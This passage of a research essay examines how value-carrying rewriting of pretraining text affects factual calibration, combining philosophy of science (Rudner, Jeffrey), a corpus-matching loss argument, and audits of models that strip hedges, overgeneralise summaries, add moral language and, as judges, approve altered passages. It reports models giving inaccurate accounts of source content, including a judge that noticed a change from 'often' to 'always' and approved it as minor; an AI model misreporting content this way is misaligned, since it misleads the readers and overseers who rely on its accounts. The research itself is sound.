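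Max Weber wanted social scientists to avoid all evaluative terms. According to Times Higher Education's *The BBC's commitment to impartiality sets an example for social science*, this would rule out words like "terrorist", and the political philosopher Leo Strauss objected that it would also stop social scientists from calling the behaviour of concentration camp guards cruel. Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, argues that critics have mostly misunderstood Weber and that his position is largely sound. A Weberian could answer Strauss by reporting exactly what the guards did, since few readers would need help judging it. That seems a good answer where the record is detailed, but it is weaker where a writer has room for only one sentence and must either write "cruel" or say nothing about the behaviour.

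Values also influence which facts a writer looks for. Sayer describes Elizabeth Anderson's work on divorce research, in which investigators who saw divorce only as a social problem overlooked its benefits to people. Others with more mixed views asked about benefits and found some. A moral outlook can therefore add true information to an account. But those researchers could interview people, while a generator has only the page and what it learned in its own training.

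Bhaskar argued that if social science shows that an institution depends on false beliefs it produces, then we should, other things being equal, condemn the institution. Lacey (1997), in *Neutrality In The Social Sciences*, replied that the argument tends not to apply to theories that give social structures certain kinds of causal role. A simpler worry is that Bhaskar's conclusion seems to need the premise that producing false beliefs is bad, which is plausible but is already a value judgement.

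### Rudner, Jeffrey and a vaccine for monkeys

A sentence can depend on values even when it contains no evaluative word. Richard Rudner argued for this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

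Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted the reasoning but concluded that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A physician may want to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian may want to give it to a pet monkey. Let $p$ be the probability that the batch is clean, $G$ the gain from vaccinating with a clean batch, and $L$ the loss from vaccinating with a contaminated one. Setting the value of doing nothing at zero, it makes sense to vaccinate when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

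$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Jeffrey gives no figures for this case, so suppose the loss is 999 times the gain for the child and 9 times the gain for the monkey. The physician then needs $p$ to be above 99.9% and the veterinarian above 90%. If tests put it at 97%, the physician should refuse the batch and the veterinarian should use it. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the hypothesis will mislead one of them, and so creates what Jeffrey calls "an unnecessary conflict between the interests of the physician and the veterinarian". Adopting the strictest standard for everybody doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake, but reporting the 97% lets both choose correctly.

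Suppose a generator replaces "the batch is probably clean (97%)" with "a responsible person never uses a vaccine that might contain live virus". The physician still gets the right advice, but the veterinarian gets the wrong advice and can no longer work out the right answer. The same warning would fit a batch with a 60% chance of being clean, which even the monkey should not receive. A reader can infer from the warning that the probability fell below some threshold, but not what the probability or the threshold was, or whose values set the threshold. A rewriter who wanted to protect children could have kept the figure and added the warning after it.

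Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either. He conceded that Rudner's objection was among the strongest against him. He also granted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and looks nothing like ordinary science. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no degree of confirmation to them.

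Later philosophers have mostly defended more careful versions of Rudner's position. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, says that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends the conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of Steele's case concerns the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, which bears directly on hedges. A scientist who has to choose between "likely" and "possible" must round a degree of belief up or down, and it seems reasonable to consider which error would do more harm. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, also gives up on value-free science, but wants to restrict values to roles such as helping to decide how much evidence is enough, without letting them replace evidence.

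Original text was therefore never free of values, as a defender of rewriting could fairly point out. But a weaker form of Jeffrey's point still holds. "Probably clean" lets more readers decide for themselves than "never use it", even if a value judgement influenced the choice of "probably".

### Why a base model matches its corpus

What a model does with all this depends on the loss that training pushes down. Take a context, such as the words "At Varnholt the crowd", and suppose that only two continuations ever follow it. Let $q$ be the share of cases in the corpus with the first continuation, say "may have fired first", and let $r$ be the probability that the model gives to it. The model's average loss in this context is

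$$\ell(r) = -q\ln r - (1-q)\ln(1-r).$$

To find the best value of $r$, set the derivative to zero:

$$\ell'(r) = -\frac{q}{r} + \frac{1-q}{1-r} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = q.$$

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. If $q$ is 0.9, a model that outputs a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.325. The loss rises to 0.350 if the model outputs 0.82 and to 0.470 if it outputs 0.99. The same result holds for any number of continuations. The average loss equals the entropy of the corpus distribution, which the model can't change, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's distribution matches the corpus's.

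To see what this means for accuracy, suppose that the corpus describes many such events, that the crowd fired first in a share $w$ of the real cases, that the corpus puts the share at $q$, and that the model puts it at $r$. Then

$$|r-w| \;\le\; |r-q| + |q-w|.$$

The left side is the model's error about the world. More training on the same corpus can shrink the gap between model and corpus, $|r-q|$, but it doesn't change the gap between corpus and world, $|q-w|$. Rewriting changes that second gap and can either widen or narrow it, because an accurate generator might correct the original writers' errors.

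This is why a base model tends to be calibrated to its corpus. When the corpus is roughly right about a subject, the model is also calibrated to the world, which may be why Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on ordinary questions. Calibration to the world depends on the text, so a developer who changes the text can lose it. Post-training can also disturb calibration, for reasons unrelated to rewriting.

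Real models fall short of the ideal because they use the same parameters for many contexts, so what they learn from one page affects what they predict on others. This could help, since a model that has read several unaltered accounts of Varnholt may give less weight to a rewritten one that contradicts them. It could also hurt, since a model trained on rewritten history may start making unqualified assertions about subjects that nobody rewrote.

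### When hedges disappear

An invented corpus shows how a rewrite can harm calibration without making any claim false. Suppose it contains 1,000 claims about the past. Writers stated 300 of them flatly, and 90% of these are true. They hedged the other 700, and 60% of these are true. A reader who treats flat claims as 90% reliable and hedged ones as 60% reliable is perfectly calibrated.

A generator rewrites the corpus and strips the hedge from 105 of the 700 claims, at random. Since 60% of the hedged claims are true, about 63 of these 105 will be. The flat claims now number 405, and the share of them that is true is

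$$\frac{270+63}{300+105} = \frac{333}{405} \approx 82\%.$$

The corpus contains 690 true claims both before and after the rewrite, so an auditor who marks each claim true or false, ignoring its strength, would find no change. But the reader who still puts 90% confidence in flat claims is now overconfident about all 405 of them. The reader's expected calibration error rises from 0 to $0.405 \times (0.90 - 0.822)$, or about 0.03.

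The result depends on which hedges the generator removes. It might remove them from dramatic but poorly supported stories to make the moral clearer or, if it is accurate on the subject, only from claims that later research has confirmed.

| Claims that lose their hedge | Flat claims that are true | Hedged claims that are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 270 of 300 (90%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |
| 105 at random | 333 of 405 (82%) | 357 of 595 (60%) |
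| 105 of which 40% are true | 312 of 405 (77%) | 378 of 595 (64%) |
| 105 that are all true | 375 of 405 (93%) | 315 of 595 (53%) |

In the last row, the unhedged claims have become more reliable, so an auditor cannot measure harm only by counting missing hedges. The auditor also needs to know whether those hedges were warranted.

An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy on one subject. Suppose the 105 random removals all fall on accounts of atrocities, where a moral instruction applies most, and that this subject had only 50 flat claims to begin with, 45 of them true. It now has 155 flat claims, 108 of them true, so the true share has fallen from 90% to about 70%. A test with questions spread evenly over history could easily miss this.

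A model trained on the rewritten corpus should state more of its claims flatly, since 40.5% of the claims in that corpus are flat, up from 30% before the rewrite. It is less clear whether its probabilities would also be overconfident. The model has no list of true claims to consult, so it can learn how reliable flat statements are only by comparing pages, such as when one page corrects another. If it does this well, its answers to a repeated question might vary about as much as they should, even though each answer sounds certain. Researchers would then have to test its wording as well as its probabilities.

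Thick terms lose information by the same arithmetic. Suppose writers called 40 governors cruel and had evidence of cruelty for 32 of them. A generator then applies the word to 60 more, of whom 12 were cruel. The word was strong evidence about a governor's conduct when it fit 80% of the governors it described. It now fits 44%, so a governor called cruel is more likely not to have been.

Nothing in the training loss forces a model to confuse what is with what ought to be. A model can learn different answers to "Was it legal?" and "Was it right?" as long as the corpus keeps the two questions distinct. It may start to confuse them if rewriting removes facts that fit poorly with the verdicts, such as the legality of a condemned practice. Suppose a corpus condemns 50 practices, of which 30 were illegal at the time and 20 were legal. If a generator omits the legal status of 15 of the legal ones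 because it weakens the moral lesson, 30 of the 35 remaining statements about legal status describe an illegal practice. Given no other information about a condemned practice, the model should then assign an 86% probability to its having been illegal, when the correct figure is 60%. It would have learned that wrong things were against the law, even though every statement about the law in the rewritten text was correct. Researchers have tested separately whether models keep descriptive and prescriptive norms apart.

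### Marked and unmarked text

Adding commentary to an unaltered source should do less damage than rewriting it, if the model can detect where the commentary begins. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts of riots in which nobody knows who fired first. In 900 of them the writer hedges, and in the other 100 the writer states outright that the soldiers did. The developer selects 300 of the hedged accounts for moral treatment, and the generated text always states outright that the soldiers fired first.

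If the generator rewrites the 300 accounts, 400 of the 1,000 accounts in the corpus will flatly blame the soldiers. The model can't distinguish rewritten pages from the rest, so it should produce accounts that flatly blame the soldiers 40% of the time, up from 10%.

If the generator writes comments instead, and a special marker precedes each of them, the corpus contains the original 1,000 statements plus 300 marked ones. The conditional probabilities are

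$$P(\text{flat}\mid\text{no marker}) = \frac{100}{1000} = 10\%, \qquad P(\text{flat}\mid\text{marker}) = \frac{300}{300} = 100\%.$$

Without the marker, an ideal model should write as it did before, because it has learned the flat claim as one speaker's habit. A model can similarly learn how a columnist writes without adopting the columnist's opinions everywhere. If the developer had added the same 300 comments with no marker or other distinguishing feature, the model could not have sorted them by speaker. It would have seen 400 flat statements out of 1,300 and should make them about 31% of the time.

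Minder and colleagues use this arrangement. Their generator writes short first-person reflections, each preceded by a special token. The training loss includes the document and the reflection but not the token, so the model learns what follows the token but isn't trained to produce it. The researchers say the document shows what the world is like and the reflection shows what the assistant values.

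That division works only to the extent that the reflections stick to values, and the design doesn't ensure that they do. Each reflection goes in at a random point, and the generator sees only the text before it. That text might cover the soldiers and the nineteen deaths at Varnholt but not the governor's claim that the crowd may have fired first. The generator could then call the attack unprovoked because it lacked that information. A real model uses shared parameters, so it might carry some of that error into unmarked text. A generator that could see the whole page would be less likely to make the mistake.

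### When the assistant speaks after the marker

The separation protects a base model when it writes without the marker. But most people use an assistant, and the commentary is meant to give the assistant its values. Post-training may therefore attach the assistant to the speaker of the marked commentary. Minder and colleagues call this step persona binding and found it to be brittle.

A crude way to picture the result is to suppose that the assistant writes like the marked speaker in a share $\beta$ of its answers and like the unmarked corpus in the rest:

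$$P(\text{flat}\mid\text{assistant}) = \beta\times 100\% + (1-\beta)\times 10\%.$$

With no attachment, the assistant flatly blames the soldiers in 10% of its answers. When $\beta$ is one half, it does so in 55%, which is already worse than the 40% that came from rewriting the pages outright. A developer who wants the values to take hold is trying to push $\beta$ towards 1.

The formula probably overstates the danger, because post-training could teach the assistant to take its values from the marked speaker and its facts from everywhere else. But the argument about loss doesn't guarantee this. If the marked speaker always condemns the soldiers and always sounds sure that they fired first, the model sees no examples of the condemnation without the certainty. It is safer for the generator to condemn the use of soldiers without claiming to know who fired first, so that the assistant learns from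 a speaker who preserves the uncertainty.

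## Audits of what language models change when they rewrite factual text

The invented corpus in the last section lost 105 of its 700 hedges. To measure how often real models make changes like this, researchers have compared source texts with the models' versions. These audits describe the text that would go into a corpus, but they can't show what a model trained on it would learn. Most of them also used no moral instruction, so they mainly measure the damage that rewriting does by itself.

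### From "may" to "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword single sentences and checked whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. They used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a hedge or a similar marker. The models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the findings in the style of the *New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain language for a patient.

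Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which sentence in each pair was more certain, without being told which was the original. To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate 240 pairs. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The judge was therefore at least as good as one person, but people agreed with each other only weakly, so any single verdict is unreliable.

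Paraphrasing changed the certainty of between 37.5% and 64.0% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Rewriting them as news changed the certainty of between 44.3% and 75.3%. The radiology figures were lower, between 12.5% and 38.3% across both tasks. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of human-written news versions of the same findings, though those writers may have had extra information and other aims.

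Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among the possible explanations for a feature on a scan, and Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Llama 3.3, the main exception, raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and it lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

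The harm from lost hedges depends on which claims lose them. Belem and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, but they asked the models how strongly they supported each scientific finding. A model's support barely correlated (about −0.1) with whether it strengthened the claim. This suggests that the models did not selectively remove hedges from claims they supported, and that real losses may resemble the random removals in the last section more than the harmless ones.

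Larger models changed fewer sentences in some cases. On news rewriting, the share of changed sentences fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did no better than the smallest. Instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the average share of changed sentences from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The instruction about certainty also roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty. This only partly fixes the problem, because removing a hedge from one claim and adding one to another makes both claims less accurate.

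The models changed certainty less often when they worked on whole documents, which is closer to what a pretraining pipeline does. In 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that the judge could match to the source. But the changes were more one-sided, with 3 to 11 increases in certainty for every decrease. These figures are more tentative than the ones for single sentences because the researchers have not yet validated this version of the judge against human judgments.

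### Overgeneralised summaries of science

A claim can also become broader while keeping its hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles with 4,900 summaries of them by ten models. Two experts coded a text as generalised if it stated its results as facts about a whole category instead of the people studied, put them in the present tense, or turned them into recommendations. The coders judged only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the broader claim was justified.

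Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised claim. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 with ChatGPT-4o, 46 with DeepSeek and 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the older Claude 2, it was 19. One abstract reported that a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option", although surgeons can perform an operation successfully without helping the patient.

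Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised claim compared with the simple request, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect resembles what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The instructions in Belem and colleagues' study did help, possibly because one of them named the property to preserve. That explanation is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and measures.

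The two studies' results also conflict on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised claim at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed more often at 0. Claude models were among the most faithful in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the least faithful at rewriting science as news in Belem and colleagues' study. A developer can't safely choose a generator or its settings from one audit.

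For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the model summaries with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The model summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised claim. This is a demanding comparison, since a university press office might have done worse than the experts.

The study also gives a baseline for the suspected confusion of what is with what ought to be. Given the simple request, each of the four older models turned a description into a recommendation in 3 to 6 of 200 summaries, and made the opposite change in 4 to 10. So these models rarely turned facts into advice when nobody asked for any. The study did not test summaries with a moral instruction, for which the same count would be very informative.

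### Human and model revisions of the same drafts

Because human editors also change texts, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' revisions with people's revisions of the same drafts. It uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had written a first draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The study gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and asked for five kinds of revision, ranging from general improvement and expansion to minimal edits and grammar corrections.

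The researchers converted every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further, mostly in one direction, into a region where no student essay lay. The shift was still large when the researchers asked the models for only minimal edits.

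Word counts showed a similar pattern. The students changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5% in most categories. When asked for general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words, 24% to 38% more negative words and 57% to 90% more adjectives. When asked for minimal edits, they still used at least 40% more adjectives. Many thick terms are adjectives, so this increase is a reason to expect some unsupported evaluation even from a generator with no moral instructions. The counts don't show how many of the new adjectives were evaluative, or whether the drafts supported them.

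Claude Haiku reversed the premise of a student's argument while correcting its grammar. The student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Haiku's version said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed from the premise.

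The study's best-known finding about stance comes from a separate experiment, in which 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use GPT-4o-mini. Some of the 55 ignored the model or used it only for information and advice, and the rest had it generate much of their text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than among people with no access.

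The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomized one, because the researchers randomly assigned only access to the model and participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, though it would dilute the effect.

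By contrast, Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models' revisions of the self-driving car essays tended to favour the technology, and they support this mainly with examples. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model's revision can change an essay's conclusion, and that the direction of the change depends on the subject. They don't show a general drift towards neutrality.

The researchers also compared peer reviews that a detector classed as machine-written with human reviews of the same papers. The machine-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average according to the abstract, but 0.3 points higher (4.43 versus 4.13) according to the results section. These reviews were new texts rather than rewrites, so they are less relevant here.

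Opinion essays differ from encyclopedia pages, and a large shift in an embedding can come from a change in style as well as a change in meaning. The study's measurements therefore show that models edit more heavily than people do, but not how often models introduce factual errors.

### Rewriting a rewrite

Errors could accumulate over several generations even if a pretraining pipeline rewrites each page only once. Some of the pages will already be machine-written, and if developers follow Aydin and colleagues' proposal, each model's training text will come from an earlier model.

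Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Llama 3.1 8B translated one news story to and from Thai. The original began with a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds, a bus had received a $50,000 fine for dropping a rock. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, which had also caused an explosion.

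Facts were lost slowly in translation through French and much faster through Thai. In the most complicated chain, which used four intermediate languages and two models, the original text supported only about 5% of the factual claims in the tenth version.

The researchers also told models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly in English while preserving the full meaning. Factual accuracy fell steadily and had not levelled off after 100 rounds. They scored accuracy by breaking the new text into separate claims and checking each against the original. This method penalises altered and invented claims but not omissions, so it may understate the loss.

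The models had only seven to nine billion parameters. Nobody plans to rewrite a page 100 times, so the first few rounds are more relevant, and Belem and colleagues tested five. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round. For the radiology sentences, the share made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For most models, the share made less certain stayed roughly flat.

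Tone can also drift over repeated rewriting. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts that models passed down a chain. The texts tended to converge on characteristic levels of these properties, more strongly for toxicity than for length. Accounts of atrocities often quote hateful language as evidence, so a chain of rewrites might alter them more than other historical accounts, though the experiment did not test this.

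### Adding an instruction about values

Models can change a text's framing, or what it emphasises and leaves out, without being asked to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries of media interviews and product reviews, and that Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined news summaries by 27 models and often found more framing than in summaries written by people, with elevated rates for science and public health. A study of value-carrying rewriting would have to subtract this background level before attributing framing changes to the values.

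Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for moral tone in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*. They took 20,980 short texts from social media and news, half of which human annotators had judged to have moral content. Twelve open models revised or rewrote each text, first with no further instruction and then after being told to emphasise any moral dimension they detected. A separate classifier scored the strength of five kinds of moral language, such as care and loyalty, before and after the rewriting.

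| Instruction | Average change in moral strength, by model (possible range −1.5 to 1.5) |
| --- | --- |
| Revise or rewrite | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Revise or rewrite, and emphasise any moral dimension | 0.18 to 0.85 |

Plain rewriting barely changed the overall strength of moral language, although it changed which kinds were most prominent. The moral instruction increased that strength with every model. The models also often added moral language to texts with no moral content, despite instructions to return those texts unchanged. A pipeline therefore may not be able to rely on the generator to leave a page about soil chemistry alone.

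Greco and colleagues did not check the rewrites for factual accuracy. Their classifier would presumably give "cruel" a similar score whether or not the source described any cruelty. The models they tested were also small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, though a preliminary test of GPT-4o gave similar results.

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) comes closest to testing both values and facts. Three models summarised 60 news articles, either with a plain request or with an added instruction to preserve the article's moral framing. One automatic measure of factual consistency generates questions from the article and checks whether the summary answers them correctly. The added instruction lowered this score for all three models, from 3.76 to 3.45 with Llama 3, from 3.55 to 3.08 with Command R+ and from 3.40 to 3.10 with DeepSeek R1. Scores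 on a second measure also fell slightly for all three models.

Eight experts then compared Llama 3's summaries of 24 of the articles and explained why they preferred some to others. Liscio and colleagues sorted these explanations into categories, including moral framing added to a neutral passage. This category made up 2.6% of the labels for plain summaries, 14.3% for summaries with the moral instruction, and 23.4% for summaries where the model first had to list the article's morally loaded words and then preserve them. Judging by the percentages, the counts were about 1 label in 38, 7 in 49 and 11 in 47, so the true differences could easily be smaller or larger.

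The same study reduced the problem by using a classifier trained on human annotations to pick out the loaded words, which the summariser then had to preserve. Added framing fell back to 2.4% of the labels, and Llama 3's consistency score recovered to 3.70. It seems safer to specify exactly which moral content the source contains than to have the generator identify it. This will not help a developer who wants to add a moral that the source lacks.

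These two audits compare ordinary rewriting or summarising with the same task plus a moral instruction. Greco and colleagues asked for stronger moral language but did not measure accuracy. Liscio and colleagues did measure it, but they asked the models only to preserve moral framing. An instruction to add a moral lesson seems likely to do at least as much factual damage, but none of the audits here tested this.

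An instruction to remove moral language could also distort facts. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), models rewrote the headlines and teasers of ten MSNBC opinion pieces to make them seem less biased. One version of the prompt called for less emotional intensity and a conservative style of communication, and explicitly allowed passive constructions. Such constructions can let a headline omit who shot whom, which was Wesley Lowery's complaint about the phrase "officer-involved shooting". The study mainly examined how readers received the rewrites.

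None of these audits covers history. The nearest work, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025), tested whether models can write convincingly in the voice of an earlier period. Output from fine-tuned models passed an automated judge, but people could still tell it from authentic historical text. If the same holds for rewritten history, a developer who uses a model to screen pages for anachronisms will miss some that a historian would catch.

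### Asking another model to check

No developer can have people read billions of rewritten pages, so a second model will probably have to decide which ones are faithful. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how well models make this judgment. The audit, run in November 2026, used 80 short passages on different topics, each with one planted change. Forty changes affected modality (for example, from "may" to "will"), 29 affected frequency or quantity (from "some streams" to "all streams") and 11 affected precision (from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent").

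Every judge then saw the change in two settings. In the first, the rest of the passage was identical to the source. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the altered sentence, which it had to copy exactly. The judge had to say whether the new passage preserved the meaning of the source, and the correct answer was no in both settings. In a third condition, the judge saw the reworded passage again and had to use a short checklist to compare every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim.

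| Judge | Approved with only the planted change | Approved with the rest reworded | Approved with the rest reworded, using the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Every approval in the table is an error. Among topics with a usable verdict in both settings, rewording the surrounding text raised the false approval rate by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM, and no topic changed in the opposite direction. The checklist then lowered the rate by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

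Some judges noticed the change and approved it anyway. One passage said that people "often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek rejected the version with only that change. It approved a version that was also reworded, calling the change from "often" to "always" minor, but rejected the same text when it had the checklist. At least some of the errors therefore came from a loose standard for what counts as the same meaning, which would explain why a simple checklist helped so much.

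Of 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing, but these could not have reversed any of the results. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards for completeness and controls that Kaliutau had set in advance. Gemma also judged its own rewrites. This might explain some of its leniency, but the largest increase came from DeepSeek, which had written none of them.

A bigger complication is that the rewriter changed more than the style. A review of 24 reworded passages found another possible change in meaning in 20 of them, although the prompt had told Gemma to keep every claim and qualification. So the rise in approvals can't be due purely to different wording around the same error. But these changes gave the judges even more reason to reject the passages, and they still approved more of them. The frequency of the changes is also a striking result about rewriting itself, though it comes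 from one reviewer and a small sample.

Value-carrying rewriting resembles the reworded condition, since the generator replaces the whole page. Suppose it rewrites 1,000 pages and strengthens a claim in 300 of them. A checker with DeepSeek's error rate and no checklist would approve about 234 of the 300. If it also approved all 700 faithful pages, about 25% of the approved pages would contain a strengthened claim, down from 30% before the check. With the checklist, it would approve about 4 of the 300.

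All four judges also saw a version of the passage that flatly denied the source, and they rejected it every time. A developer who tested a checker only on such obvious contradictions would conclude that it worked perfectly and overlook the problem. A better test is to plant small changes in fully reworded pages, as Kaliutau did, and count how many the checker misses.

The checklist isn't ready for this use either. Kaliutau did not include faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so nobody knows how many good rewrites it would reject. It also requires the judge to reject any text with an added proposition. A moral lesson is usually an added proposition, so the checklist, applied literally, would reject most value-carrying rewrites, including accurate ones. A developer would have to tell the checker to allow new moral judgements but not new facts, and that rule is hard to apply to thick terms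 such as "cruel", which both describe and judge.

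## Pretraining experiments on rewritten pages, with and without a moral aim

Testing whether the changes found in these audits matter requires training one model on the rewritten pages and another on the originals, then comparing their factual recall. Researchers have done this many times, but mostly with ordinary web pages that a generator rewrote to improve their quality, because good web text is scarce. These experiments serve as a control for value-carrying rewriting, since moral guidance can't have caused any factual loss in them. The main experiment with a moral aim is SafeLM, whose published results include factual recall scores.

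### Rewriting for quality

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini (2024) used an off-the-shelf chat model to paraphrase web pages in set styles, such as Wikipedia's or a list of questions and answers, and then trained new models on a mixture of originals and paraphrases. This made pretraining about three times as fast on C4, a noisy web corpus. Maini attributes the gain to the paraphrases being higher in quality than ordinary web text and similar in style to the tests used to evaluate the models.

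The second reason matters for anyone using test scores to look for factual damage. A model trained on millions of questions with short answers may score higher on a quiz without having learned more facts, and the higher score could hide a loss of facts.

*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes REWIRE, a method that treats web pages as rough drafts to improve, not just paraphrase. Llama 3.3 70B identifies a page's purpose, plans an improvement and writes a new version, and it may fill gaps with information from its training. A classifier then keeps the top tenth of the new pages. Adding these to the best original pages raised the average score on 22 tests by 1.0 points for a model with one billion parameters, 1.3 points for three billion and 2.5 points for seven billion. The three-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points when 60% of the text was original, but only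 0.2 points with an equal mixture. Models trained only on rewrites did worse than models trained only on originals.

One page in their appendix is spam, made up of random words around phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The rewrite is a tidy guide to inserting an Excel spreadsheet into OneNote. The source contains no such instructions, so the generator must have drawn them from its training. An auditor would have to check them in OneNote itself.

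In a second example, the rewrite stays closer to its source, a clumsy page that promotes surgery without blood transfusions. The page discusses cost and the need for fewer transfusions. The rewrite adds that the method reduces the risk of complications from transfusions and improves patient safety. Those claims may well be true, but they aren't in the original, so they are inventions in the fidelity terms used earlier. The generator added them even though nobody asked it to promote anything.

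Nguyen and colleagues checked fidelity by comparing embeddings of 1,000 pages with embeddings of their rewrites. The rewrites were more similar to their sources than random pairs of pages were to each other, but less similar than Wikipedia-style paraphrases. This kind of check can detect a change of subject but is much less likely to detect a missing "may", since the sentence would have nearly the same embedding without it. The classifier doesn't check facts either. Its examples of good text were synthetic instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so a clear explanation can score well whether or not it is true. The researchers acknowledge the risk of more hallucinations in the training text and suggest adding filters for truthfulness in future work.

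They also tested factual knowledge, and the rewrites seemed to help. An average over seven tests of world knowledge rose from 44.0% to 45.7% at three billion parameters and from 51.3% to 54.3% at seven billion. But only some of the seven tests ask a model to produce a fact from memory. Another is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which the larger model improved from 32.6% to 44.7%. If the average weights all seven tests equally and uses the same MMLU score, that one test accounts for

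$$\frac{44.7 - 32.6}{7} \approx 1.7$$

of the 3.0 points. The other six tests would then have gained about 1.5 points each on average. That is still a gain, so rewriting for quality evidently doesn't have to damage recall, even when the generator is free to add material. But it is a smaller gain than the headline figure suggests, and it comes from a corpus in which half the text was original.

Some developers now train the generator to rewrite faithfully instead of relying on a prompt. *RePro* (2025) uses small models trained this way. It also addresses a common objection to these experiments, that the computing power used for rewriting could have gone to more training. When total computing power was equal, a model trained with rewritten text still beat one trained only on original text in all five categories of tests. This is good evidence that the gains are real, but it doesn't show that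 each rewrite kept its source's claims.

### Which rewrites help a model recall facts

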